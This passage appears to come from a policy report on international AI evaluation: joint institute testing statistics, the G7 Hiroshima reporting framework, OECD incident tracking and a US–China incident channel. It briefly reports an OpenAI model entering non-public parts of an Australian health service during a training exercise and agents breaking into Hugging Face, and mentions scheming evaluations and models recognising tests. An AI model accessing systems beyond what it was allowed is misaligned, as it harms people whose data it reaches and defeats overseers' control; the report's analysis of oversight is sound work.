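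(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*),

where *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For 3 in 100, this gives a true rate of about 1% to 8.5%. For 8 in 100, it gives about 4% to 15%. The ranges overlap, so the two results may not differ at all.

A direct calculation also suggests that the gap could be due to chance, which the overlap alone doesn't establish. If the model's true rate of unsafe answers were 5.5% in both tests, chance would produce a gap of five or more unsafe answers about one time in six. Each institute would need about 325 requests to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between 3% and 8%.

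The same problem affects the real tests. With 156 tasks and a pass rate near 50%, the margin of error is about eight percentage points either way. Model A passed 57.1% of tasks in English and 47.4% in Farsi, and even that gap could be partly or wholly due to chance. The leak and fraud test used a single attempt per task, so it could not measure how much an agent varies from one attempt to the next. In the cyber test, both models succeeded in some attempts and failed in others on about half of the InterCode exercises.

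More requests would not help if the two institutes were measuring different things. This could happen if one worked in English and the other in Cantonese, because a literal translation can change what a prompt tests. The law where the reviewer lives can also change it. One prompt in the February 2025 test concerned the copyright of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. The Canadian reviewers pointed out that the copyright had expired in Canada in 2016, so helping the user was no longer a violation there.

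The institutes may also grade differently. If one uses an AI judge and the other uses people, a disagreement rate of 15%, as in Telugu, could easily hide or create a gap of five percentage points. Human reviewers in the agent test also disagreed with each other about whether there was harm, and sometimes about whether a task was malicious. They might disagree, for instance, about an agent that sends a patient's details to a doctor without removing the name.

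Finally, the settings may differ. In the pilot, a fault in how programs read the answers and a length limit changed Singapore's maths score by more than six points. To find out whether the model has become more dangerous, an institute first has to rule out all of these other explanations, and it can do so only if the other institute shares its prompts, logs and code.

The members made some progress on this between tests. For the cyber part of the second test, they agreed on the prompts in advance and all used Inspect, AISI's free evaluation software. They reported that this saved time and made answers easier to compare across languages.

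### Who does the work

An institute can take part in a joint test without being able to run one. Adan and colleagues recorded each member's role and found that the institutes that led a test also ran the models. Singapore and the UK ran models in all three tests, Australia in two, and the US, Japan, France, Korea and the EU in one each. The reports do not record Canada or Kenya running a model in any test.

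Kenya's contribution still grew. In the second test, its staff reviewed answers in Kiswahili. For the third, they wrote ten new tasks about fraud, phishing and impersonation, which are risks that matter in Kenya. But Singapore ran those tasks on its own platform and supplied the instructions for grading them. The AI judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, and neither India nor Kenya controlled the judges.

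Adan and colleagues argue that arrangements like this increase participation without giving countries the ability to evaluate AI independently. They want every participant to have direct access to the models and to lead some part of the test.

There is a reasonable case for dividing the work, since it would be wasteful for ten institutes to build the same system. Canada, a rich country, also had nearly the same role as Kenya, and Adan and colleagues accept that the documents can't show whether either country chose its role. The members published the prompts from the second test, which lets others repeat it, but doing so takes computing power and staff. Nothing on the public record suggests that the Kenyan institute could tell a regulator next month, without outside help, whether a new model would help with mobile-money fraud.

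### What the members agreed

After San Diego, the members published eight points of agreement, which appear in the UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. Most are ordinary good scientific practice:

- Decide what a test is for before running it.
- Describe the methods well enough for others to repeat the work.
- Choose settings that suit the purpose, which may be to find a model's best performance or its typical performance.
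- Check the quality of the results, for example by reading transcripts.
- Report each evaluation separately.
- Write the main findings so that non-specialists can understand them.
- State the uncertainty and make the test resemble real use.
- Consider different languages and cultures.

The joint tests had shown why several of these points were necessary. Under the third, for example, the American and British scores on SQuAD2.0 could both be valid, as long as each team explained what it was trying to measure.

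The members didn't agree on whether every evaluation needs a "risk model", meaning an account of how the ability under test could lead to real harm. They also left open what evaluators should do first when money and time are short, how much they should publish, how flexible report templates should be, and how to test a whole AI system rather than the model inside it.

Several members have since proposed answers. Singapore wrote about testing whole systems, and France about priorities. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* presents good reporting as necessary for informed decisions and oversight. According to AISI, Canada's institute would disclose as much as possible about purpose and method, but withhold dangerous details such as successful jailbreaks or test questions about weapons. This is a sensible compromise, though it makes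 results about the most serious risks the hardest for outsiders to check.

In July 2026 the members met in Seoul and completed their first guide to best practice. According to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026), the guide is for third-party evaluators who assess models for governments and businesses. It builds on draft guidance that CAISI opened for public comment earlier in the year, so the US has influenced the Network's written standards despite its absence from the third test.

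The most specific advice in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026) is to split test questions into three separate sets: two to five questions for a first look, about 70–80% for adjusting the prompts, and about 20–30% for the final score. Evaluators should not look at the last set until they have finished adjusting. This prevents a common mistake, in which evaluators adjust their prompts until a model does well and then report its score on the same questions. That score will be too high because the prompts now suit those questions.

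The members also recommend scoring every model's answers by the same criteria, but they allow different prompts for different models, since a prompt that works well for one may work badly for another. They advise evaluators to compare AI judges' verdicts with human ones on a sample of answers, run each question several times and report margins of error. Evaluators should also record whether a model's safeguards were on and report when a model mentions that it seems to be in a test, though a model may recognize a test without mentioning it.

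The Network's own tests had weaknesses by these standards. Two of them relied on single attempts, and the reports on those parts give average scores without margins of error. The Network ran the tests mainly to learn, and the later guide improves on them.

The guide's larger limitation is that it covers only automated tests that already exist, mostly of what a model can do. It leaves out red-teaming, studies of how much a model helps a person, tests of how a model tends to behave, and detailed advice on agents. It offers no guidance on interpreting the results. Governments worry most about agents that can break into networks and models that help people build weapons, and evaluating those dangers requires several of the methods the guide omits. After Seoul, the members said they would turn next to agents, a year after their joint test had shown how hard agents are to evaluate.

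The Network has improved how its members test, and its guide could help countries that are just starting to test models. But nobody has to follow the guide, and the Network can't demand access to a model or stop a company from releasing one. Its methods could gain legal force only through a member's own rules. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, for example, companies are already expected to show that their evaluations are valid and that others can reproduce them.

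## The G7's code of conduct and company reports

The G7 asks companies to describe the testing they already do, while the Network's members work on how to test models. The G7's work on advanced AI is called the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP). Through it, the G7 wrote a voluntary code of conduct and had the OECD build a questionnaire, the Reporting Framework, in which organisations explain how they follow the code. The OECD publishes the answers on its website. Neither the G7 nor the OECD gets access to models or runs tests through this process.

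### From Hiroshima to the Reporting Framework

The G7 leaders started the process at their summit in Hiroshima in May 2023, soon after chatbots had made generative AI a political subject. They published the code and a set of guiding principles on 30 October 2023, and their digital ministers adopted both that December as part of a wider policy framework. The leaders meant companies to follow the code while governments worked out more lasting rules, and they promised to find ways to monitor whether companies did so.

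The G7 took more than a year to keep that promise. In March 2024, under Italy's presidency, G7 ministers meeting in Trento asked the OECD for help. The OECD drafted a questionnaire with experts from business, universities and civil society, and tested it between July and September with 20 organisations from ten countries. The participants ranged from developers of advanced AI to firms that sell compliance and auditing services, according to *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024), a summary by the Italian presidency. The OECD launched the final version on 7 February 2025, with a first deadline in mid-April.

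Japan has also gathered support outside the G7. The Friends Group it launched in May 2024 had 66 member countries and regions by March 2026, according to CAIDP. Governments that join declare support for the process's principles, and a linked group of companies and international organisations encourages developers to file reports.

### What the code contains

The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* lists 11 actions. In brief, developers should:

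1. Identify, evaluate and reduce risks throughout a system's life, including before release.
2. Look for weaknesses, incidents and misuse after release, and deal with them.
3. Report publicly on what their systems can and cannot do, and on suitable and unsuitable uses.
4. Share information about risks and incidents with other developers, governments and researchers.
5. Adopt and publish policies for managing risk.
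6. Protect models, data and servers, including against insiders.
7. Help users recognise AI-generated content, for example with watermarks.
8. Give priority to research that reduces risks.
9. Give priority to AI that helps with problems such as climate change, health and education.
10. Help develop technical standards and use them.
11. Manage the quality of training data, and protect personal data and intellectual property.

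Under the first action, developers should test their systems at several points, especially before release, and should use independent outsiders as well as their own staff. The G7 names the dangers to look for, including help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, interference with critical infrastructure, and models that copy themselves or train other models. It also mentions discrimination, disinformation and events that could set off a chain reaction affecting a whole city. Weapons and cyberattacks, which the G7 listed in 2023, are still the main subjects of the British and American institutes' tests.

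Under the second action, developers should keep monitoring a system after release and make it easy for users and outside researchers to report faults, for instance by offering rewards. Under the third, they should publish a report on every significant new release, with details of the safety evaluations and the results of red-teaming. A company that did all this thoroughly would publish much of what an outside evaluator wants to know.

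However, the code leaves developers to decide what counts as thorough testing. It sets no minimum amount and doesn't define "independent". A developer could pay a contractor to test a model for an afternoon and truthfully report that it had used external testing. The G7 says companies should not develop or deploy AI in ways that pose substantial risks to safety, security or human rights, but it sets no threshold for "substantial", so companies decide that too.

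### How a company files a report

An organisation can file a report if it is based in an OECD country, in a member country of the Global Partnership on AI (an intergovernmental initiative), or in a jurisdiction that has signed up to the OECD's recommendation on AI. It doesn't have to develop frontier models, and companies that only use other firms' models can also file.

The organisation then fills in an online form. The first version had 39 questions in seven sections, according to *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, a Brookings Institution study by Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026). Most were open questions. In the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, for example, one question asks how the organisation tests whether a model is fit to leave the development stage, and another asks how it deals with misuse after deployment. Respondents could write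 as much or as little as they liked, about one model or the whole company. The OECD's *How to complete the HAIP Reporting Framework* estimates that the form takes three to four hours to complete, depending on how easily staff can find the information.

Before submitting its report, the organisation confirms that its answers are accurate to the best of its knowledge. It must leave out confidential information, so the report contains only what the organisation is willing to let competitors see.

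OECD staff then check that the organisation is based in an eligible place, that it has answered every question, and that its links work. They do not assess whether the answers are true, according to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. They may ask for supporting information that stays private, but they do not use it to verify the report. The OECD publishes the answers in full and displays the organisation's name and logo under the "HAIP Brand". It warns readers that this is neither an endorsement nor a certificate of compliance with the code.

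The organisation should file again every 12 months. The OECD may remove it from the brand page if it doesn't, if it ignores a request for more information, if it knowingly gives false answers, or if its conduct doesn't match its report. Removal is the only penalty in the process. Because OECD staff don't check the substance of reports, somebody else, such as a journalist or a former employee, would first have to discover any mismatch.

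### Version 2.0

By 2025 the G7 was focusing more on getting businesses to use AI. At their June summit in Kananaskis, Canada, the leaders launched a plan for AI adoption and presented the Hiroshima Process as a way to build the trust that adoption requires. In December, ministers meeting in Montréal asked the OECD to make the published reports easier to understand.

The OECD launched version 2.0 of the questionnaire on 28 May 2026, at an event alongside the G7 digital ministers' meeting in Paris. The OECD (2026) says it designed this version to attract more participants, particularly small and medium-sized firms, after a pilot with organisations from seven countries. Microsoft, which itself files reports, contributed to the informal task force behind the new version, according to SecurityBrief Asia.

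The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0* has 31 numbered questions, many with follow-ups. It keeps the seven sections of the earlier version but replaces much of the free text with tick-boxes. Respondents now state whether they develop models, build applications or deploy other people's systems, and the OECD recommends questions for each role.

Some of the new questions require more specific answers from frontier developers than the old ones did. A developer has to explain how it decides that a severe risk has become "unreasonable", who can approve a release, and what evidence they need. It also ticks the kinds of testing it uses before and after deployment, and states whether any institute from the Network takes part.

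Other questions concern AI agents, such as whether the company can interrupt an agent mid-task and whether it logs what agents do. The OECD also asks how developers isolate models during tests, for example by restricting their internet access. The incident during AISI's cyber test has made that question more important. Developers must also explain how they use reports of incidents, which the OECD tracks separately.

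Tick-boxes should make the new reports easier to compare than the old ones, since readers can count how many developers say they use outside testers. But the reports may give less detail about any particular test. The OECD no longer asks developers to describe in their own words how they test a model before release, although some broader questions leave room for it. A company can tick "Independent third-party red teaming" without naming the tester, the model or the result, and the OECD doesn't ask how much access or time the testers had.

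### OpenAI's report and Anthropic's answer

OpenAI's first report, the *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (April 2025), is one of the more informative on testing. According to the report, OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before it deploys a model with capabilities rated "High" or further develops one rated "Critical". A group of senior managers reviews safety evaluations before major launches, a board committee oversees decisions about risk, and a joint board with Microsoft reviews some launches.

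The report also describes how OpenAI tested GPT-4o, a 2024 model. More than 100 outside red-teamers, who between them spoke 45 languages and came from 29 countries, tried out several versions of the model in the months before launch. OpenAI says it has also worked with the British and American institutes, METR and Apollo Research. METR tested how well the model o1 could work autonomously and do AI research, and Apollo tested it for "scheming", in which a model secretly pursues its own aims.

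OpenAI says that after releasing a model, it uses automatic filters, human reviewers and investigators who look for abuse. It also pays outsiders who find security flaws and has a form for users to report strange behaviour.

Readers can check some of this against other sources. For example, the British and American institutes published results from their joint test of o1, which confirms that they worked with OpenAI. But OpenAI's answers include no test scores, and the company doesn't disclose in them whether any red-teamer's finding delayed a launch, how often its filters miss abuse, or how many incidents it has recorded. For results, it refers readers to the system cards it publishes with major models.

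Those documents are also selective. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, that it has the final say over what goes into a system card (*Indicator Survey Responses*, 2025). It shows evaluators its planned summaries before publication, and they may publish their own work after OpenAI reviews it, but they need its approval to publish results from the red-teaming period. Readers therefore can't tell whether an evaluator found something that OpenAI left out.

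Readers also cannot judge whether safeguards are "sufficient", because the company's own leaders decide that and the report contains no measure outsiders could use to check their decision. This matters more now that GPT-6.2 Astra has a Critical rating.

Anthropic filed its first report on the same day. OpenAI wrote several paragraphs about how it tests models before release, but Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) has a single sentence that refers readers to a section of the Transparency Hub on the company's website. Anthropic answered most of the other questions the same way.

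Linking to its own website lets Anthropic keep one page current instead of repeating itself in several places, and that page may be more detailed than an answer on a form. But the company can change its website at any time. Someone who follows the link in 2026 may not find what Anthropic was telling the public in April 2025, so the OECD's copy is a poor record of what the company promised. A reader comparing the two companies also has to gather Anthropic's information from other pages.

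The length of a company's answer reflects how it chose to fill in the form and is weak evidence of how well it tests its models. Anthropic's answer is brief, but the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) praises the company for solid evaluations of whether its models can scheme or do AI research autonomously, and for committing to outside audits.

Both reports soon went out of date. The next ones from OpenAI and Anthropic appeared on 2 October 2026, almost 18 months later, although the OECD asks for a new report every year. OpenAI then launched GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so its latest report predates its latest model.

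### How many reports exist, and who is missing

Different sources give different numbers of reports, mainly because they counted at different times. The dates on the OECD's public list explain most of the differences:

| By | Total reports | What was new |
|---|---|---|
| 23 April 2025 | 19 | The first round |
| 28 May 2025 | 20 | TELUS Digital |
| 18 November 2025 | 24 | Milestone, Amazon, Hitachi and ABEJA |
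| 29 December 2025 | 25 | Infosys |
| 30 November 2026 | 60 | 35 reports in 2026, 19 of them from new organisations |

The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, the page that invites new submissions, states that the OECD's 2025 analysis covered 25 reports. The analysis covered only 20, because the other five organisations had not yet filed.

The 60 reports come from 44 organisations, because 16 of the original 25 filed again in 2026. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic have reported in both years. Amazon reported only in 2025. Meta, xAI and the French developer Mistral have never filed, and neither has any Chinese company. No British or Italian organisation has filed either, although both countries belong to the G7.

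Mistral and Amazon were among the organisations that promised in May 2026 to complete the new version. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications counted 57 such pledges at the launch. By the end of November, only about 20 of those organisations had a 2026 report on the OECD's list. Some organisations that weren't on the list of pledges, including Anthropic, also filed reports.

The G7 wrote its code for developers of "the most advanced AI systems", but only a handful of the 44 participating organisations develop such systems. The others include RATP, which runs much of the public transport in Paris, and Fayston Preparatory School in South Korea. Their reports may well be useful to other transport operators and schools.

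### The OECD's analysis of the first reports

In September 2025 the OECD published *How are AI developers managing risks?*, an analysis by Perset and Fialho Esposito of the first 20 reports. They summarised the organisations' answers on each of the seven subjects and called their findings preliminary. All 20 organisations had volunteered, and the analysis is based on what they wrote about themselves.

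Approaches to risk varied widely. Larger technology companies tended to consider risks to society and had more advanced ways of evaluating them, while smaller organisations concentrated on their own sectors. Many respondents reported red-teaming and using AI tools to test other AI systems. Developers of highly capable models had set thresholds at which they would add safeguards, according to the OECD's summary of the analysis, *G7 AI transparency reporting*.

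Companies' disclosures depend largely on who their customers are. Those that sell to consumers often publish documents about their models, while those that sell to other businesses tend to put this information in contracts, which the public can't see. Most organisations told users when they were dealing with AI, but few had adopted technical markers such as watermarks. The OECD's *Shaping trustworthy AI*, an earlier review of the first 19 reports, adds that companies disclosed their training data inconsistently. Some relied on outside audits or expert panels to check how they managed risk.

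These findings fairly reflect what the participants said. They can't show how common a practice is in the industry, because companies with little to report had less reason to take part. They also can't show whether the practices work. The companies' own descriptions are therefore not enough to support the OECD's (2025) claim, made when it announced the analysis, that leading developers were "taking significant steps to make their systems more robust and secure".

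Bogen and colleagues separately studied the first 24 reports and collected 110 survey responses from researchers, companies, policymakers and others. The reports ranged from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten mixed these with details of particular models, and one concentrated on its models. Eight wrote mainly as developers, six wrote mainly as deployers, and the rest mixed the two or did something else. About a third relied heavily on links to other documents. These differences made it very hard for a reader to compare one company's testing with another's.

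The OECD planned to base its next analysis on the reports it received by 1 September 2026, but it doesn't appear to have published that analysis by early December. The tick-boxes should let it count how many developers report a given practice, which was difficult with free text, though the answers will still be unverified.

### Is voluntary reporting enough?

Business at OECD, which represents business at the OECD, welcomed the Reporting Framework in its *Statement on the G7 Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework* (2025) as a common format that can make companies' efforts to reduce risk easier to compare. The group also hopes the framework will bring national rules closer together, so that a company doesn't have to explain itself differently in each country. The first round of reporting didn't make comparison easy, but version 2.0 of the framework makes it easier.

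Reporting also takes little time, because companies only have to describe work they have already done. The OECD estimates three to four hours, and even several times that would be manageable for a small firm. Version 2.0 has an optional question about staff time and expenses, which could produce a better estimate. A test such as Zero Energy takes far more work, but no questionnaire could have produced its results.

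Some participants found that preparing a report helped them because legal, technical and management staff had to agree on who was responsible for what. This may be the most convincing benefit for smaller firms. It probably matters less at a frontier developer that already has a safety team and publishes system cards.

The number of participants is a weaker argument for the scheme. Meta, xAI, Mistral and every Chinese developer are absent, which matters more than having dozens of small companies take part, although forty-four organisations is a respectable total for a voluntary scheme in its second year. Because joining is voluntary, a company that would compare badly with others can stay out.

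Participants also strongly objected to any ranking of the reports. They argued that ranking would punish honesty, and it could, because a company that admitted a weakness could rank below one that kept quiet. But the G7 set up the reports partly so that people could compare companies, and customers who compare them will inevitably prefer some to others. Outside groups such as the Future of Life Institute already publish grades, and companies can't prevent that by keeping scores off the OECD's website.

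The lack of verification is the most serious weakness, and Bogen and colleagues recommend strengthening verification. The OECD could start without becoming a testing body. Developers now state whether an institute from the Network takes part in their testing, and the OECD could ask the institutes to confirm those answers before publication. This would take little effort, but it would leave most of the questionnaire unchecked.

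In June 2025 CAIDP, which belongs to the process's group of partner organisations, urged the G7 to turn the principles into enforceable law. It described the process as critical progress but argued that voluntary commitments would not give people the legal clarity they need to protect their rights.

Some evidence suggests that legal requirements can lead companies to disclose more about safety even if they have not taken part in voluntary reporting. The Future of Life Institute found in summer 2026 that Meta and xAI, which have never filed a report with the OECD, had published fuller safety frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached, as had Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. However, the institute also found that the companies' frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds and independent audits. Even when the law requires companies to describe their safety work,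 someone with access to the models still has to check whether the descriptions are true.

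## Tracking incidents across borders: the OECD monitor and the US–China channel

When an AI system harms someone, outsiders can learn things about the system that its developer never reported. An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes or contributes to harm, and a near miss is one that could have done so. The OECD collects news stories about both. In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for telling each other about AI incidents.

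### What incidents add to testing

Incidents serve as a kind of evaluation after release. Users try a product far more often than testers do, and in ways testers did not think of, so they run into rare faults that tests miss. Some users may also act on a harmful answer. Incidents also show how the whole system behaves, including the software around the model and the people who rely on it.

But a list of incidents is a poor guide to how often a system fails, because outsiders rarely know how much people use it. If the number of conversations with a chatbot doubles in a year while reported incidents rise by half, the rate of reported incidents per conversation falls by a quarter.

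Somebody also has to notice the harm and connect it with AI. If a bank turns down a loan because of a faulty model, the applicant may never learn that the bank used one. A dangerous ability produces no incidents until somebody misuses it, so incident data can't replace tests like AISI's.

### How the OECD's monitor works

The AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) is a public database that an OECD expert group is developing with support from the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation. Its definitions come from the OECD's *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (2024). An event is an incident if the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four kinds of harm:

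- injury or damage to people's health;
- disruption of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights, or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to such harm, so near misses generally count as hazards. The OECD grades events by severity, with separate terms for serious incidents and disasters. Because the definition of an incident includes development, a model can cause one before anyone releases it.

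AI models do most of the sorting. In its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the OECD describes the process it has used since November 2024:

1. Event Registry, a news service that processes over 150,000 articles a day, groups articles about the same event. The OECD retrieves the groups with AI-related tags, such as "generative AI" or "self-driving car".
2. A small OpenAI model, GPT-4o mini, reads a summary of each event and removes those that seem irrelevant. A larger one, GPT-4o, labels the rest as incidents, hazards or unrelated events.
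3. The same models label each article separately. If most of the articles about an "incident" describe a hazard, the event becomes a hazard.
4. A third OpenAI model, o3-mini, writes a title and summary and fills in details such as the country, the type and severity of harm, and who was affected. It works from three articles by different outlets.
5. The system looks for the ten most similar entries already in the monitor, and o3-mini decides whether the new event belongs with any of them.

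The OECD therefore uses OpenAI's models to help decide whether a story about an OpenAI product counts as an incident. This does not necessarily distort the results, but the OECD could check by having another company's model label a sample of the same stories.

The OECD gives two rates for new entries, about 10 and about 30 a day, without explaining the difference, and it gives no running total alongside them. At those rates, the monitor would have gained between about 7,500 and 23,000 entries since November 2024, on top of the older ones. That uncertainty matters to anyone citing the monitor as a count of AI harms.

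### How news coverage distorts the picture

The monitor can include only what journalists write about. Harms that companies settle privately, or that happen in places with few reporters, will probably not appear. The OECD acknowledges that its entries are likely only a subset of all incidents, and it doesn't independently verify the stories.

Journalists also lose interest in some subjects and take up others. In *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, the OECD sorted the monitor's stories into 14 themes, including child safety, cyberattacks, privacy and health. Some themes grew as a share of the coverage, some shrank, and others rose and fell. Because these are shares, the share for privacy stories could shrink as coverage of deepfakes grew, even if privacy violations were becoming more common.

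The OECD adds articles to an entry for only four days after an event, and its software writes the summary when it creates the entry. First reports of an accident are often wrong, and an investigation can take months. The OECD warns that articles published after the four days are likely to appear as a separate event, so it could count one accident twice, with the better account in the second entry.

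The software can also make mistakes that nobody sees. If the small model wrongly removes an event in the second step, the larger model cannot restore it. The OECD used older machine-learning methods before November 2024 and is still relabelling the earlier entries, so a jump in the numbers around that date may come from the change of method.

### A common form for reporting incidents

The OECD also wants governments to record incidents in the same way, so that people in one country can learn from failures in another. Its proposal, *Towards a Common Reporting Framework for AI Incidents*, lists the details that a report should contain. Countries that use it can still respond to incidents under their own policies.

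To draw up the list, the OECD studied its own system for classifying AI, its portal on product recalls, the monitor, and the separate AI Incident Database. It found 88 possible criteria for describing an incident or the system involved, then cut them to 29 based on how relevant and common they were and on advice from policymakers and experts. Seven are mandatory, including a description of the incident.

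A short mandatory part makes sense, because a hospital or a small firm may know what went wrong without knowing much about the model. But it means a report can count as complete with most of the criteria left blank.

It is unclear which governments, if any, have adopted the framework. The OECD itself uses some of the criteria to describe entries in the monitor. It is also developing a way for people to submit incidents directly. It plans to add court rulings and regulators' decisions, which would bring in facts that come out long after the first news stories.

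### An OpenAI model in an Australian health service

News reports can reveal little about an incident without the developer's records, as a case from June 2026 illustrates. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of Australia's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service during an internal training and evaluation exercise. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had accessed records about individual patients. The OECD's definitions cover development, so they apply even though the model was not yet a product.

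If the monitor's software processed this story, it could fill in some details easily and others only provisionally:

| Detail | What the press could supply | What would still be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Title, summary, industry | Enough for a short entry | – |
| Country | Australia, where the service is | Where the model was running |
| Type and severity of harm | OpenAI's statement about patient records | Logs that would confirm it |
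| The AI system | The developer's name | The exact version, its instructions and its tools |
| Cause | Little beyond the fact of a training exercise | How the model got in, and why nothing stopped it |
| Frequency | One known case | Whether other runs did the same |

The choice between "incident" and "hazard" depends partly on the missing logs. If the model opened no patient records and did no other damage, "hazard" is a reasonable label. If it did open them, it probably violated people's privacy, which would make the event an incident. The Australian service may have its own logs, but only OpenAI can see what the model was trying to do.

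Outsiders could at least use a deployed model and try to reproduce the fault. They still couldn't tell how many other users had run into it, or whether the company had changed the model since.

### The US–China channel

News stories and voluntary reports are of little use when a government has to decide within hours whether it is under attack. Suppose an American company's AI agent escapes from a test and breaks into a Chinese hospital's network. Investigators in China might trace the intrusion to the United States but be unable to tell whether anyone ordered it. With a quick message, the US government could explain that the intrusion was an accident and help them stop it.

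During Xi Jinping's state visit of 23–25 September 2026, he and Donald Trump agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents. Economic officials had already discussed early warnings at talks in New York, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*.

The two governments published nearly identical commitments in different terms. The Chinese text, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), announces a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", with the next exchange "in November 2026", and "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". The White House text, quoted alongside the Chinese one in the news report *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), announces a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", with the next exchange "by November 2026", and a channel for "SI incidents".

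*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House also said both sides had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". The Chinese text doesn't use the term. The omission may not matter, since the Trump administration uses "SI" for AI in general, but the two sides could disagree later if one takes the term to mean only the most advanced systems.

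Neither text defines an incident. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) offers a way to judge how much remains open. It identifies seven features of any reporting system:

- its purpose;
- who sends and receives reports;
- which types of incident count;
- whether harm must already have happened;
- whether reporting is compulsory;
- whether the person reporting can stay anonymous;
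- what happens afterwards.

The US and China have agreed in outline on the channel's purpose and named themselves as its two parties. Anonymity hardly matters between governments. They have not yet publicly defined the other four features.

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said either government should be able to notify the other swiftly of a serious incident involving its own models, EconoTimes reports. But "swiftly" could mean an hour or a week, and neither side has announced who would staff the channel. It is also unclear whether a country would have to report an accident that harmed nobody in the other country, such as the break-in by OpenAI's agents at the AI platform Hugging Face in July.

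The US and Chinese militaries plan a separate agreement on crisis communication, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). An AI accident that looked like a military cyberattack could fall under both arrangements, so officials would need to know in advance which one to use.

A message also helps only if the recipient believes it. A government could order an attack and call it an accident, while a government that reported a real accident would reveal a weakness in its companies' security. According to EconoTimes, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution warns that distrust could hold back cooperation. Chan suggests starting with limited technical information that reveals nothing sensitive.

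American and Chinese officials held a first dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and later that year Presidents Xi and Biden affirmed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva channel did not survive the change of US administration, mainly because of how it was staffed, according to the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. The new channel would be more likely to last if permanent officials ran it on both sides.

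### Did the November exchange take place?

It is unclear whether the exchange due by November took place. On 10 November, Bessent said that Trump and Xi's coming meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. China's summary of the September agreement had not mentioned testing. A week after Bessent spoke, the governments had not announced a separate date for the exchange.

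The leaders met on 19 November and discussed AI. Xi called for closer coordination on safety risks and for keeping AI under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The next day, Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Neither account mentions a session of the Dialogue or a working channel. The governments could count the leaders' conversation as the promised exchange, but it would be a poor substitute for a meeting of technical officials.

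### Which events each system would catch

News tracking, voluntary reports and notices between governments would pick up different events. The ratings below are judgements based on how each method works, because the OECD's submission process is unfinished and the US–China channel has no public record of use.

| Event | News tracking | Voluntary company report | US–China notice |
|---|---|---|---|
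| A chatbot's advice injures a user, whose family tells a reporter | Likely | Possible | Very unlikely |
| A company stops an agent just before it escapes from a test | Only after a leak or disclosure | Possible | Only if officials consider it serious |
| A model makes many small errors that nobody connects with AI | Unlikely | Possible, if the company studies its logs | Very unlikely |
| An American agent damages a Chinese power grid | Likely, but perhaps days later | Possible, but perhaps too late | Likely, if the channel works |
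| A French model causes serious harm in Brazil | Likely | Possible | Unlikely |

Unlike the other two, news tracking doesn't need the company or its government to cooperate. Journalists can report what a developer would rather hide. But they are much less likely to hear about near misses, which matter because a company can learn from them before anyone gets hurt.

Voluntary reports could supply near misses and their technical causes, but companies have little reason to disclose embarrassing failures. Confidential reporting would make it easier to be honest, though the public would learn less. A legal duty to report serious incidents would also cover companies that don't report voluntarily, but neither the OECD nor the G7 can impose one.

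A notice between governments could be the fastest of the three, but an American or Chinese company would first have to recognise the incident and tell its own officials. The other 191 UN members might hear nothing. Some governments have called for a shared UN reporting system.

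## The UN scientific panel and its first report

Most of the UN's 193 members belong to neither the G7 nor the Network, and few have an institute that can test a frontier model. In August 2025 the General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI ("the Panel") so that all members could draw on the same scientific advice. Its 40 experts review published research and cannot require companies to give them access to their models.

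### What the General Assembly asked for

The idea for the panel came from an advisory body set up by the UN Secretary-General. After nearly a year of work, the advisers concluded that international talks on AI needed a common factual basis, according to Minkara (2026) of the UN's information centre in Washington. Governments promised to create the panel in the Global Digital Compact, an agreement of September 2024. The General Assembly set out its duties eleven months later in resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025).

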